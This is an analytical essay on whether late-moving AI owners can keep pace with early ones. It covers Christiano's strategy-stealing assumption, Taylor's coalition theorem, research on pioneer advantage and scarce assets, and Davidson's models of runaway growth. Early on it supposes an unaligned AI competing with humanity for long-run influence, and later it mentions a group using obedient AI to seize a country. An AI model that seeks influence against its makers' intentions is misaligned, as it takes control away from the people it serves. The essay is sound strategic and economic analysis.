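# First-Mover Advantages and Assets That Cannot Be Copied in Competition Among AI Owners

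## Why copying a rival's strategy might be enough

A first-mover advantage is a benefit that a party gains by taking a position or developing a capability before its rivals. A firm can gain one by signing up the only supplier of a part, and a state can gain one by occupying a strait. The owner of an AI system, meaning the person, firm or state whose instructions it follows, might gain one too. If AI systems come to do most of the work of earning money, designing machines and running armies, an owner who gets good ones early might use them to pull further ahead, and late movers might never catch up.

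This section assumes that every AI system faithfully does what its owner wants, which is a goal of AI alignment research but which nobody can yet guarantee. Owners would still want different things. Some would have human-centred ends and spend a good part of their resources on people's welfare. Others might want only growth and reinvest every gain. It is natural to fear that the growth-only owners would win, because they would spend nothing on welfare.

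One hopeful possibility is that other owners can have their AI do whatever a growth-only owner's AI does to get ahead. If it makes money by trading shares, theirs can trade shares too, and they can spend the proceeds differently.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) makes this argument about a slightly different contest, between humans and an "unaligned" AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Suppose the AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, the AI should end up with no more influence than any one group, and humans should end up with 99% of the total. This conclusion depends on the *strategy-stealing assumption*, which is the claim that for any strategy the AI could use to influence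 the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence.

The same reasoning applies if the rival is an owner who cares only about growth and has an obedient AI, rather than a machine with its own goals. The argument is also a little easier to make, because Christiano thought alignment failures were the most important way his assumption could break, and assuming obedient AI rules them out.

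Influence is *flexible* when its holder can decide later what to use it for. Christiano needed this condition because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, so they have to gather resources before they settle on goals. The condition also helps identify which plans are worth copying. Suppose a rival that wants to fill the universe with paperclips starts by earning money and buying factories. An owner with almost any other goal could copy that part of the plan exactly and keep the money for their own use, but would gain nothing from copying the part about making paperclips. Christiano expected that good plans for shaping the future would mostly rely on such all-purpose means. He was less sure about influence that does not come from resources. In a parliament with obscure rules, for instance, some manoeuvre might favour one set of values, and people with other values might have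 no equivalent.

He concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason from, as long as one keeps looking for cases where it fails.

### The theorem behind the 99 groups

The arithmetic of the 99 groups comes from Jessica Taylor's short post *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which proves a version of it. In a *unit-sum game*, n players simultaneously submit one action each. Player i then receives a share sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) of a fixed prize, where a₁, …, aₙ are the players' actions and x is a fact about the environment that the players do not know. Shares are never negative and always sum to 1.

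The game is *symmetric* if exchanging two players' actions exchanges their shares and leaves everyone else's share alone. To put it exactly, take any list of actions a, and let a′ be the same list with the actions of players i and j exchanged. Then for every x:

sᵢ(x, a′) = sⱼ(x, a), sⱼ(x, a′) = sᵢ(x, a), and sₘ(x, a′) = sₘ(x, a) for every other player m.

So a player's share depends on what everyone does, and never on who the player is or where the player happens to stand.

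Taylor's theorem concerns a coalition that contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1. If the coalition knows how the remaining players choose their actions, it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever x turns out to be. The proof is short:

1. Cut the coalition into k − 1 blocks, each as large as the group of outsiders. Any players left over can do as they like.
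2. Let each block choose its actions independently, by the same rule (possibly a lottery) that the outsiders use.
3. By symmetry, every block now has the same expected share as the outsiders. That makes k groups with equal shares, and k equal shares cannot sum to more than 1, so the outsiders get at most 1/k. The coalition gets the rest.

With k = 100, this is Christiano's example. The coalition has to know the outsiders' rule, but it doesn't have to coordinate better than they do, because the blocks act separately.

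In an example with three players, a prize lies in either the North or the South, and nobody knows which. Each player goes to one or the other. Those who chose correctly split the prize equally, and if nobody did, all three split it. Two players form a coalition, and the third, the outsider, always goes North.

| The coalition's plan | Its share if the prize is in the North | Its share if the prize is in the South |
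|---|---|---|
| Both go South | 0 | 1 |
| One goes each way | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both go North, like the outsider | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Copying the outsider guarantees the coalition 2/3, its fraction of the players, even if the coalition has no idea where the prize is. No other plan guarantees as much.

The game is no longer symmetric if, before it starts, the outsider fences off the North so that nobody else can collect there. If the outsider and a coalition member then exchange actions, their shares do not exchange. The coalition also loses its guarantee. When the prize is in the North, the coalition gets nothing, and copying the outsider's walk there does not help, because the outsider gets the prize as a result of the fence, not the walk.

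Taylor noted a general form of this difficulty, which is that the right action for gaining resources in the real world depends on facts such as one's location. She suggested treating an "action" as a method for turning one's own circumstances into a plan for gathering resources, but left open how anyone could infer a rival's method from its behaviour well enough to copy it.

The theorem is also weaker than the 99% example suggests, because the guarantee rises in steps. A coalition with 60% of the players is guaranteed only half the prize. A colour game from the discussion of Taylor's post shows that a better proof could not raise this guarantee. Five players each pick red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the prize (if all five pick the same colour, all five split it). Two players agree to pick one of each. If the other three, who make up the 60% coalition, all pick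 the same colour, they get nothing. If they divide two and one, the less popular colour has one player from each side, so the three get half the prize between them, which is the most they can get.

### Where the name comes from

The phrase "strategy stealing" comes from the mathematics of board games. In Hex, two players take turns claiming cells on a board of hexagons. One tries to connect the top to the bottom, the other the left to the right, and the geometry rules out a draw. The mathematician John Nash noticed that one can tell which player should win without knowing how to play well. Bodwin and Grossman (2019) sketch his argument in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*.

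If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could claim any cell, ignore that move, and then follow the same strategy. If the strategy called for the cell already claimed, the first player would claim another at random. The extra stone can only help, so the first player would win too. Both players cannot win, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since there are no draws, the first player must have one.

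Nash's argument needs two properties, which *Infinite Hex is a draw* (2022) sets out. The board must be symmetric, so that swapping the colours and reflecting the board turns one player's position into the other's, and an extra stone must never be a disadvantage. Chess lacks the second property because a player would sometimes rather not move at all, so the argument does not apply to it. Hex has both properties, and the first player has a winning strategy on boards of every size, according to *On the Complexity of Connection Games* (2016), provided the players do not use the swap rule. People adopt that rule, which lets the second player take over the opening stone, to cancel the advantage of going first.

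The argument that gave Christiano's assumption its name is a proof of first-mover advantage. In it, the first player steals the second player's strategy. This works because the first player can do everything the second player can and has an extra stone on the board. The second player cannot steal the first player's strategy in the same way, because they are one stone short.

This does not refute Christiano, who took the name from Nash and the reasoning from Taylor, but it matters for late movers. Nash's proof favours whoever moves first, and Taylor's theorem covers games in which nobody moves first, so neither result is reassuring for a party that enters after the first move.

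### Keeping a share is different from catching up

Christiano assumes only that copying preserves each party's share of influence, not that a small late mover can become the leader's equal by copying the leader. His assumption compares groups of similar size, and in his example the AI that starts with 1% finishes with 1%.

Suppose a leader has 80 units of resources and a late mover has 20. The leader finds a way to double its holdings every year, and the late mover copies it perfectly from the start. After three years they have 640 and 160 units. The late mover still has 20% of the total, consistent with the argument, but the gap between them has grown from 60 units to 480. To catch up, the late mover would have to grow faster than the leader, and copying the leader's plan perfectly only lets it grow at the same rate.

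The smaller party needs an extra assumption to show that it can even keep its share, because Taylor's guarantee applies to large coalitions. In the 80/20 split, the leader can divide into four blocks, copy the late mover with each, and keep at least 80%. The late mover can then get at most 20%. Christiano makes the same point about strategies that depend on finding partners who share one's values, which a majority can steal from a minority "but not the other way around".

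The further premise that size brings no advantage of its own would guarantee the late mover a minimum payoff, but another of Taylor's theorems shows how badly that premise can fail in a perfectly symmetric game. In a three-player version, everyone names a number from 1 to 100, and those who named the most popular number share the prize. Two players who can confer pick a number at random and both name it. The third player has a one in 100 chance of matching it, and even then gets only a third of the prize. The third player can't copy this strategy alone, even with a complete understanding of it, because it takes two people to carry out.

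For competition among AI owners, the assumption is weaker than its name suggests. An owner with a fifth of the world's resources who copies flawlessly might hope to keep a fifth, which is not parity. That could still be a good outcome, since a fifth of a much larger total may be plenty for human-centred ends.

### Eleven failures, and one that is missing

Christiano's post is mostly a list of eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. Apart from alignment, the list covers these:

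- Values may drift from one generation to the next.
- Institutions may come to serve their own ends.
- Humans are fragile in ways that machines are not, and people who can be talked into things are fragile in another way.
- Some values may be easier to persuade people of than others.
- A party may bargain by threatening to destroy everything.
- Reckless parties can take risks that careful ones will not.
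- Parties with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to coordinate.
- Simulated civilisations might complicate the picture in ways that are hard to think about.
- People care about things other than long-run influence.

The last of these is most relevant to growth-only owners. If an AI with 1% of resources spends all of it on gaining influence, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs, Christiano reckons the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence. He regards this as a one-time loss and thinks a majority could recover some of it, for example by taxing savers.

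The eleven concern what the parties want, how easily they can be hurt or persuaded, and how well they work together. None is about a position that somebody already holds. Lukas Finnveden grouped them in much the same way in a comment beneath the post: some goals are easier to pursue than others, the real world is not unit-sum, and humans want more than influence. Wei Dai, another commenter, came closest to raising the issue by asking whether "resources" included things like control of strategic locations and technologies with long lead times. Christiano's answer dealt with whether an owner would recognise that such things were valuable, but nobody discussed whether an owner could still get them.

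A likely reason for the gap is that humans start the example with 99% of everything. They already hold the valuable positions, so only the newcomer has to worry about arriving late. In a contest between owners, some of whom started years before others, the latecomers don't have that protection.

### Does anyone have to copy anything?

Critics in later online discussions pointed out that some strategies work only for whoever uses them first. One gave the example of a gunfight in which the slower man plans to copy his opponent's strategy, but that strategy is to shoot first, so he is shot before he can copy it. The same critic added that mirroring a stronger player's moves also fails in games like gomoku, because the imitator is always a move behind.

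The reply was that this misreads the assumption as advice to imitate. The assumption is only that if one side has a good strategy, an equally good one exists for the other side. Christiano had similarly told Wei Dai that he pictured an AI using whatever procedure its rival had used to find a strategy, rather than watching the rival and repeating what it did.

This reading of Christiano is right, and it answers the gomoku example, but it answers the gunfight example less well. Two equally good planners will reach equally good plans only if they have equally good options, and a first mover can change the options. If a coast has only one deep harbour, the first shipping company to plan a port can build there, and a second company using the same planning procedure will have to settle for a worse site.

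The unsigned essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives two other reasons why one investment fund might fail to copy another: the rival hides its methods, or the copying fund has no engineers able to carry them out. The shipping company has neither problem. It knows what its rival did and could have done it just as well, but to copy it now, it would need a second harbour. If there is one a few miles along the coast, or if the rival will rent out berths at an affordable price, the company has a strategy that is equally good or close enough, and the assumption still holds.

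Even where such a strategy exists, somebody has to find it. Nash proved that the first player can win at Hex, but his proof doesn't show how. Bodwin and Grossman studied two families of games, one of which includes Hex, where strategy stealing shows that the first player has a good opening move. They proved that finding such a move is "PSPACE-hard", meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Owners with equally capable AI would at least face this difficulty on equal terms, while an owner with weaker AI would be at a disadvantage.

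### Stopping a rival instead of copying it

Christiano has one more reply, which does not depend on symmetry. He points out that a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something harmful, so a large coalition does not have to rely on copying. In the harbour case, the other companies and the towns along the coast might forbid any one firm to own the port, or make the owner share it, even if they had no harbour of their own.

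Late movers' strongest protection is probably their ability to block the first mover together. This is hard, because they have to notice what the first mover is doing while they can still prevent it, and they have to agree on a response. Christiano's list of ways that copying could fail includes the worry that a small party with simple goals could organise itself well while the majority could not. He was not very worried about this, and thought that lotteries, agreed divisions of the proceeds and shared voting rights would let people with different aims pool their strength. In a comment summarising Christiano's post, Rohin Shah agreed that humans who held 99% of resources would probably keep them if they had aligned AI and did not fight among themselves.

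Those conditions are harder to meet when the competitors are rival firms and states than when "humans" are treated as a single side. A late mover with a fifth of the world's resources does not hold a majority, so it can stop a leader only if others join it. A first mover that comes to control more resources than everyone else combined can also use that majority to keep late movers out, so the others have to act before that happens.

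## What can be copied and what only one owner can hold

An owner building AI systems might need a chip design, a supply of chips, and a place with enough electricity to run them. A rival who gets hold of the design can use it without taking it away from anybody. A chip that is busy with one owner's work can't do another's at the same time, but a factory can usually make more chips. If the electricity comes from a dam in the only suitable gorge in the region, nobody can make a second gorge for a rival to use.

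Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) gives the standard definitions. A good is *rival* if one party's use of it precludes another's, and *non-rival* if one party's use doesn't limit another's at all. The design is non-rival, while the chip and the site are rival. Romer distinguishes rivalry from *excludability*, which is the owner's ability to stop others from using the good. Rivalry depends only on the technology, but excludability also depends on the law. A patent or encryption can keep competitors from using a design that would cost almost nothing to copy.

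An owner might fail to copy a leader for two reasons. The leader may be withholding something that could be copied, in which case a leak, a licence or an expired patent would solve the problem. Or the leader may be using the only example of a rival good, which nobody else can use at the same time even if information about it leaks.

Human skill is rival in Romer's scheme. A person who can add cannot be in two places at once, and teaching a second person to add takes as much work as teaching the first. An AI model's skill is closer to a design, because its owner can copy the file of trained parameters onto more machines, although each running copy needs chips and electricity. If AI takes over most work, much of what used to be rival becomes non-rival. That helps strategy-stealing, but it leaves owners competing over whatever is still rival. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a paper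 on firms that delegate their planning to AI, describes a similar view of ordinary firms as a recurring theme in recent management research. In this view, AI technology spreads quickly, so a lasting advantage has to come from the data, routines and other resources around the technology.

Non-rival goods can also favour big owners. In Romer's example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive, and a factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year. A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output, and nobody has to design the drive again. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours and got a 30-megabyte drive, two factories would produce three times the original amount of storage. Romer writes output as F(A, X), where A stands for non-rival inputs such as the design and X for rival ones such as factories and workers. For any λ above 1:

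F(A, λX) = λF(A, X), but F(λA, λX) > λF(A, X).

An owner with ten factories gets ten times as much from a design as an owner with one, for the same engineering cost. This matters little if late movers can copy the design, but if the leader can keep it secret, being small is a handicap, and it is no longer true that size brings no advantage of its own.

### One site among a hundred groups

If one of Christiano's hundred groups, each with 1% of the world's resources, owns the gorge, the other 99 can copy how it builds dams, hires engineers and spends the proceeds, but they cannot also hold the site. Like the fence around the North in the three-player game, the gorge breaks the symmetry that Taylor's theorem needs, so the theorem no longer guarantees the 99 groups 99% of the prize.

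How much they lose depends on what the site does for its holder. Suppose it lets the holder's resources grow by 30% a year while everybody else's grow by 20%. After t years the holder's share is

1.3ᵗ / (1.3ᵗ + 99 × 1.2ᵗ).

That comes to about 36% after 50 years and 86% after 80. The holder passes the halfway mark in the 58th year.

These figures rest on the strong assumption that a single gorge keeps speeding up the growth of its holder's whole fortune for 80 years. Over that time, everyone else's holdings grow about two-million-fold at 20% a year, and the holder's fortune grows even more. A real dam has a limited output, so it may be more natural to suppose that the site pays its holder an income, which might stay constant or rise as the rest of the economy grows. The table compares these cases. In every row, the holder's fortune grows by 30% in the first year.

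| What the site does for its holder | Share after 10 years | After 50 years | After 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises growth on everything the holder owns, permanently | 2.2% | 36% | 86% |
| Raises growth on everything the holder owns, for ten years | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Pays an income that rises by 20% a year | 1.8% | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| Pays a constant income | 1.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

A late mover who watched only the first year could not tell which row of the table it was in. The difference between 1.5% and 86% comes from whether the advantage grows with its holder. A site with fixed output will usually be nearer the bottom.

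### Three ways to rescue the assumption

A defender of strategy-stealing can answer that the gorge is also a resource, so its holder started with more than 1%. But the starting share that would make the first row match the assumption's prediction depends on when one checks. It is 36% if one checks after 50 years and 86% if one checks after 80. If one can only work out the starting share from the result, the assumption is true by definition.

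In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) had to avoid a similar problem when they studied market pioneers, the firms that sell first in a new product category. If researchers define categories too narrowly, they can call the leader of every subcategory its pioneer, and no evidence could count against the theory that pioneers win.

One could instead value the gorge before the race begins, at the price other owners would pay for it. *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) summarises a relevant argument that the management scholar Jay Barney made in 1986. If firms can buy everything they need, and buyers judge its worth correctly, a resource will cost about as much as it earns. A firm then does unusually well only if it knows more than other buyers or is lucky. So if every owner foresaw what the gorge would do, its holder would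 have been rich from the start, and the assumption could survive. But a first mover may buy before anyone else foresees this, and then the starting price is too low. Valuing the gorge this way also does little for late movers, because it guarantees them a share only of what the gorge's holder was not already going to get.

Late movers may not need to own the gorge, however, if they can rent it or find a substitute. A holder who knows what the site is worth will charge about that much, so a tenant may get the electricity while the holder gets most of the gain. The option of building a substitute helps late movers by limiting what the holder can charge, even if nobody ever builds it. If a gas plant could make electricity for 10% more than the dam's holder charges, the holder could raise the price by at most 10% before tenants left.

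A substitute can also make the original asset much less valuable. Dierickx and Cool give the example of Xerox, which dominated the market for low- and medium-volume copiers and had an extensive service network. Canon designed copiers that needed less servicing, so it didn't have to match the network, and much of the network's value disappeared.

The last reply is that advantages decay. In the row of the table where the benefit ends after ten years, the holder's share stops rising at only about 2.2%. The holder keeps that share, however, because every group grows at the same rate from then on. Copying preserves existing shares, including any that grew while copying was impossible. Decay therefore limits how much late movers lose, but it doesn't help them recover what they have already lost.

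### What a pioneer gains and what it pays for

Most research on going first is about firms. Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery reviewed it in *First-Mover Advantages* (1988) and identified three main sources of advantage. A pioneer can lead in technology, because it has more practice at making the product or has won a patent race. It can acquire scarce assets, such as physical resources and other inputs, before its rivals. And it can sign up buyers who would later face a cost to switch brands.

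The gorge is a scarce asset that only one owner can hold. A lead in technology consists largely of knowledge that many firms can use at once, so the lead lasts only as long as the pioneer can exclude others or keep learning faster than they do. Customers fall between the two, since a late mover can win them with an offer good enough to cover the cost of switching.

Contracts can also create scarcity. Golder and Tellis note that when a product has only a few suppliers, a pioneer can sign long-term agreements that stop them from supplying anyone who enters later. Even if the suppliers' factories can be copied, a late mover who needs parts this year still can't get them.

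Lieberman and Montgomery also reviewed the drawbacks of going first, and Golder and Tellis list four of them. Late entrants can get the same technology more cheaply by benefiting from the pioneer's spending. Technology may change, letting a newcomer start with something better. Customers' tastes may change, as they did in soft drinks, where the favourite flavour went from lemon to ginger ale to cola. Established firms can also be slow to reinvest, which can be sensible when a pioneer has better uses for its money and may prefer to collect profits while its market share shrinks.

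The Japanese electronics firm Matsushita generally let Sony innovate, then entered the market with its own strengths in manufacturing and marketing. This strategy earned it a nickname meaning "electronics that have been copied". It is close to what strategy-stealing needs, because Matsushita took the non-rival part of Sony's work and already had its own factories and sales force. An owner without those would have gained much less from the same idea.

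### Why a late mover cannot always spend its way level

Dierickx and Cool asked why a rival cannot always build an asset that it cannot buy. Some assets, such as a reputation for quality or the trust of customers, have no market, and a firm has to earn them through years of consistent behaviour. They compare such an asset to the water in a bathtub, where spending is the flow from the tap and decay is a leak. The owner can increase spending at any moment, but the asset takes time to build up.

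Spending faster to build up an asset also brings diminishing returns, which Dierickx and Cool call *time compression diseconomies*. In their example, a visitor asks a British lord how to grow such a fine lawn, and the lord recommends good soil, good seed, and regular watering and mowing for five centuries. Similarly, doubling research spending for half as long typically adds less know-how than spending at the ordinary rate for the whole period.

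Catching up faster can cost much more. Suppose, hypothetically, that a year's progress is proportional to the square root of that year's spending, and that the leader spent 1 unit a year for ten years. To reach the same level in five years, a late mover must make twice the progress each year, which takes 4 units a year, or 20 in all. Doing it in one year takes 100 units, ten times the leader's total. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* derives this kind of cost from a formal model in which effort has diminishing returns.

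Contrary to that rule, a late mover can't catch up on some assets however rich it is, because a step takes a fixed amount of time or because an organisation can absorb only so much at once. *Diseconomies of Time Compression* (Costa, Cool and Dierickx, 2018) lists both cycle time and such limits on absorption among the causes of slow accumulation. Capable AI might shorten the thinking parts of a project, but an owner who started three years ago cannot have a ten-year record of keeping its promises.

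Barney replied to Dierickx and Cool in *Asset Stocks and Sustained Competitive Advantage*, arguing that one can analyse the cost of building an asset over many years much like a purchase price. That seems right as accounting, but it is less help to a late mover who needs the asset by a deadline, because getting it in time may be unaffordable or impossible at any price.

Dierickx and Cool describe four other features that affect how hard an asset is to imitate:

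- Having a lot of an asset can make it easier to add more, which they call *asset mass efficiencies*. A laboratory with a large stock of know-how is often better placed to make the next discovery, and a network with many users attracts new ones.
- One asset may depend on another. A firm without a service network hears fewer suggestions from customers, so it may find it harder to improve its products.
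- Nobody may know exactly how the asset came about, including the firm that has it. Imitators then don't know what to imitate.
- Assets erode at different speeds. Know-how becomes obsolete and customers forget brands.

Fast erosion usually helps late movers, but it isn't enough by itself for them to catch up. A leader whose know-how goes out of date every year can stay ahead if its existing stock lets it replace that know-how more cheaply than anyone else can. Erosion is most damaging to a leader that also faces time compression, because the leader must then keep rebuilding something it cannot rebuild quickly.

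### How often pioneers stay ahead

Before 1993, the evidence seemed to favour going first. In one widely used business database, pioneers had an average market share of about 29%, and 70% of market leaders were pioneers. Golder and Tellis suspected that these figures overstated the advantage, because the database left out firms that had failed and relied on the rest to describe themselves. More than half called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same category.

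They went back to publications from when each market was new, drawing on 450 articles and 125 books. Their main results cover 36 product categories in three samples. The first contained 17 fairly recent consumer products, such as microwave ovens and light beer. After its results surprised them, they added two samples that should have favoured pioneers: 12 categories from a list of markets known for their long-lasting leaders, and seven with well-known supposed pioneers, such as Xerox in copiers. The historical record showed that 3M had sold copiers nine years before Xerox.

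Of the pioneers in the 36 categories, 17 (47%) had failed, meaning that sales under the original brand name had ended. The average pioneer's market share was 10%, counting failures as zero. Only four pioneers (11%) still led their markets. In categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer had led for five years.

Golder and Tellis also looked at *early leaders*, the firms with the largest share when a market began to grow quickly. On average, these firms had entered 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8% had failed, and 53% still led. Golder and Tellis attributed this to early leaders' willingness to commit large resources to a market once they saw the opportunity.

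This comparison is a little unfair to pioneers, because early leaders are by definition firms that have already beaten their competitors, while pioneers include every firm that entered first. To learn whether going first is risky, we need to compare pioneers with all early followers, including the unsuccessful ones. Later research on American industrial goods did this and found that 66% of 167 pioneers survived at least ten years, compared with 48% of 267 early followers. Much of the gap came from the period when the pioneer had the market to itself. When survival was measured from the arrival of the first follower, the gap shrank from 18 percentage points to 7.

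*Order of market entry and survival risk*, a doctoral dissertation from Purdue University, found that in industrial markets for incremental improvements, the 184 pioneers had significantly higher survival rates than the 298 early followers. In industrial markets for really new products, the 55 pioneers had no such advantage over the 101 early followers. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* similarly found that, across 36 product categories, pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology.

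A first mover can also survive with a large market share without doing well. William Boulding and Markus Christen (2003) found in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* that being first to market lowered long-term profits on average, for both consumer and industrial goods. Lieberman thinks that first movers do badly on balance and that going first is better only "in some circumstances", according to *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, UCLA Anderson Review's look back at nearly four decades of research.

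These studies are good evidence against assuming that whoever starts first will win. They are weaker evidence about the gorge, because they count firms that sold something first, whether or not those firms held anything their rivals couldn't get. Most makers of light beer or microwave ovens held nothing of the kind. Of the four pioneers that still led, Bell's telephone company came closest because it had patents, but it came to dominate only after settling a patent dispute with Western Union, which cost it 20% of its revenues for 17 years. To judge whether an AI owner could keep a lead through a site, a supplier or an orbit, one has to look at the particular asset rather than at averages over product categories.

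### Five questions to ask of an asset

The theory and the evidence suggest five questions for each case:

1. Can a late mover rebuild the asset? This depends on whether it knows how, and on whether extra spending would shorten the work.
2. Can it substitute something else? The substitute need not resemble the original, as Canon's copiers showed, but it has to do the same job at a bearable cost.
3. Can it buy or rent the asset? A holder may refuse to deal with a rival, or may charge so much that the rival gains nothing.
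4. How fast does the asset's value decay? Upkeep matters here as well, since a leader may be able to renew its advantage more cheaply than others can create one.
5. Does holding the asset help the holder gain more? If it pays a fixed income, late movers may lose only a little. If it speeds up the growth of everything the holder owns, even a small owner can end up with most of the world's resources.

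The answers depend on how much time the late mover has. A late mover who could build an adequate replacement in eight years is safe if the leader needs 50 years to pull far ahead, but in serious trouble if the leader needs only two.

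## When a lead grows and when it fades: two economic models

The owner of the gorge got ahead because its resources grew by 30% a year while everyone else's grew by 20%, but the example assumed both rates. Two recent economic models try to explain where such a difference could come from, and neither requires the leader to own anything like a gorge. In one, a larger economy grows faster because of its size alone. In the other, a lead in AI can help the leader extend it while copying shrinks it, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

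### Growth that speeds up with size

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly all the world's output without attacking anyone. He considers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to prevent this.

In recent history, economies have doubled in size roughly every 30 years. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes don't change, as with the leader who had 80 units and the late mover who had 20. Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI and robots that can do all the work people do, could change this. An economy can already use its output to build more machines, but not more workers. With AGI it could build workers too, and they would produce more output, which could be used to build still more workers.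 The growth rate would then rise as the economy got larger.

He illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The formula follows from assuming that the growth rate is always k times current output, so that an economy twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. The table follows two blocs that start with 60% and 40% of world output, with k = 1.

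| Time | Larger bloc's output | Smaller bloc's output | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 15.00 | 1.11 | 93% |

At about t = 1.67, the larger bloc's output becomes infinite, while the smaller bloc's has only tripled. No real economy could have infinite output, so the formula can only describe the period before growth reaches some limit.

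Both blocs follow the same formula with the same k, so the smaller one is already using the larger one's strategy. Its share still falls from 40% to 14% by t = 1.5. Christiano's argument depends on the premise that size brings no advantage of its own, but in this model the larger bloc's advantage comes entirely from its size.

The smaller bloc is on the same path as the larger one, 0.83 time units behind, and this delay never changes. A fixed delay matters more when growth is faster. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, Davidson imagines one country whose output is 50% larger than another's. At today's growth rate of 3% a year, the larger economy is about 14 years ahead. If both countries later double their output every two years, the same 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times the other's.

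Growth of this kind has a historical precedent. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) noted that growth in world output has sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, when labour, capital and technology could all increase as output rose. In the richest countries, however, growth in output per person has been steady for the last 150 years. He attributes this partly to the demographic transition, in which people in richer societies began to have fewer children, so more output no longer led to more workers, a link that AGI would restore.

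Automating AI research might not make growth accelerate. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derive a condition under which it does. Research has diminishing returns, which slow growth, but progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth accelerates explosively if these two feedback loops together outweigh the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and other sectors only 5% automated, this happens within six years. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

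### Late movers can be the larger bloc

One of the four objections Davidson considers is that countries trade, so they are not the separate economies the formula describes. If several countries trade extensively, it makes more sense to treat them as a single economy and put their combined output into the formula.

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Suppose every country gets AGI at the same time, and the others trade with one another but not with the United States, forming a bloc with three times its output. With k = 1 and starting outputs of 0.25 and 0.75, the American share falls from 25% to 10% by t = 1. Davidson doubts that the United States could avoid this by bargaining, because a country whose share shrinks when it refuses to trade is in a weak position to demand better terms.

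A country or bloc must therefore have more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson finds it plausible that an AI leader could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a little over 70% of the total. The same rise would give China two thirds. The analogy is loose, because Britain started from a small share and never came near a majority. Reaching a majority might be easier for a coalition, since the United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

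The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Making chips, for example, involves specialised steps in many countries, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to recreate those steps. Davidson replies that the loss could be temporary. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third, a leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half. A few weeks or months of lost growth might seem minor once economies double every year or faster. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or use the threat of withdrawal to get a better deal.

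This reply works if the break hurts both sides about equally. But if it cuts the leader's output to a third and everyone else's only to a half, a lead of 60 to 40 becomes a tie at 20 to 20. Late movers who control an input that the leader can't quickly replace are in a much better position than their share of world output suggests.

Another objection is that a winning coalition would set a precedent for its own breakup. If 100 people held equal shares of the world economy and growth was accelerating, 51 of them could trade only with one another and outgrow the other 49. But then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer never to start. Davidson's most convincing answers are that a shared ideology might hold a coalition together, and that a government could stop part of its own country from splitting off. He adds that members might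 take the risk anyway, or use AI to make binding promises. This world is much less secure than Christiano's, where each of the 99 groups could expect to keep its 1% by copying.

### Why diffusion is the strongest objection

Davidson takes the objection about technological diffusion most seriously. In the table, the smaller bloc uses the same methods as the larger one but has to make every discovery itself. In reality, late movers can adopt others' discoveries, which is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods in the twentieth century.

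Davidson describes a future in which American AI systems tell German workers how to use existing German factories to build advanced robots. Both sides profit, because the AI supplies the thinking while Germany supplies labour, machines and materials. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so he expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen abroad even if the United States has a big lead in AI. The robots would then build the next generation of robots wherever they were. A leader that wanted to outgrow everyone else would have to prevent this kind of trade, which would be difficult because its own companies would profit from it.

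Each of these sales makes both sides richer, but it also teaches the buyer's country something about the technology. The seller has no reason to worry about that. To keep America's lead, the government would have to ban the sales or make foreigners pay extra for what they learn, while Chinese companies tried to win the same customers. Even if it succeeded, it would also have to stop hacking and spying, and keep rivals from taking apart any chip or robot they could get.

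The objections about trade and self-sufficiency may not hold for a leader that is large and willing to accept a temporary slump. Overcoming diffusion is harder because it takes a large, coordinated effort against the commercial interests of the leader's own firms. Davidson imagines two ways this might happen. A small group might seize control of the leading country and use obedient AI to run it, or the United States and its allies might extend their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is unsure whether diffusion would otherwise keep late movers competitive.

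Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, disagreed in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that human engineers might need months or years to reverse-engineer a foreign product. If the leader's AI made progress 100 times faster than normal, the product would be obsolete before they finished. Davidson replied that late movers would have AI too, and that it should speed up copying at least as much as inventing, because copying starts with more clues.

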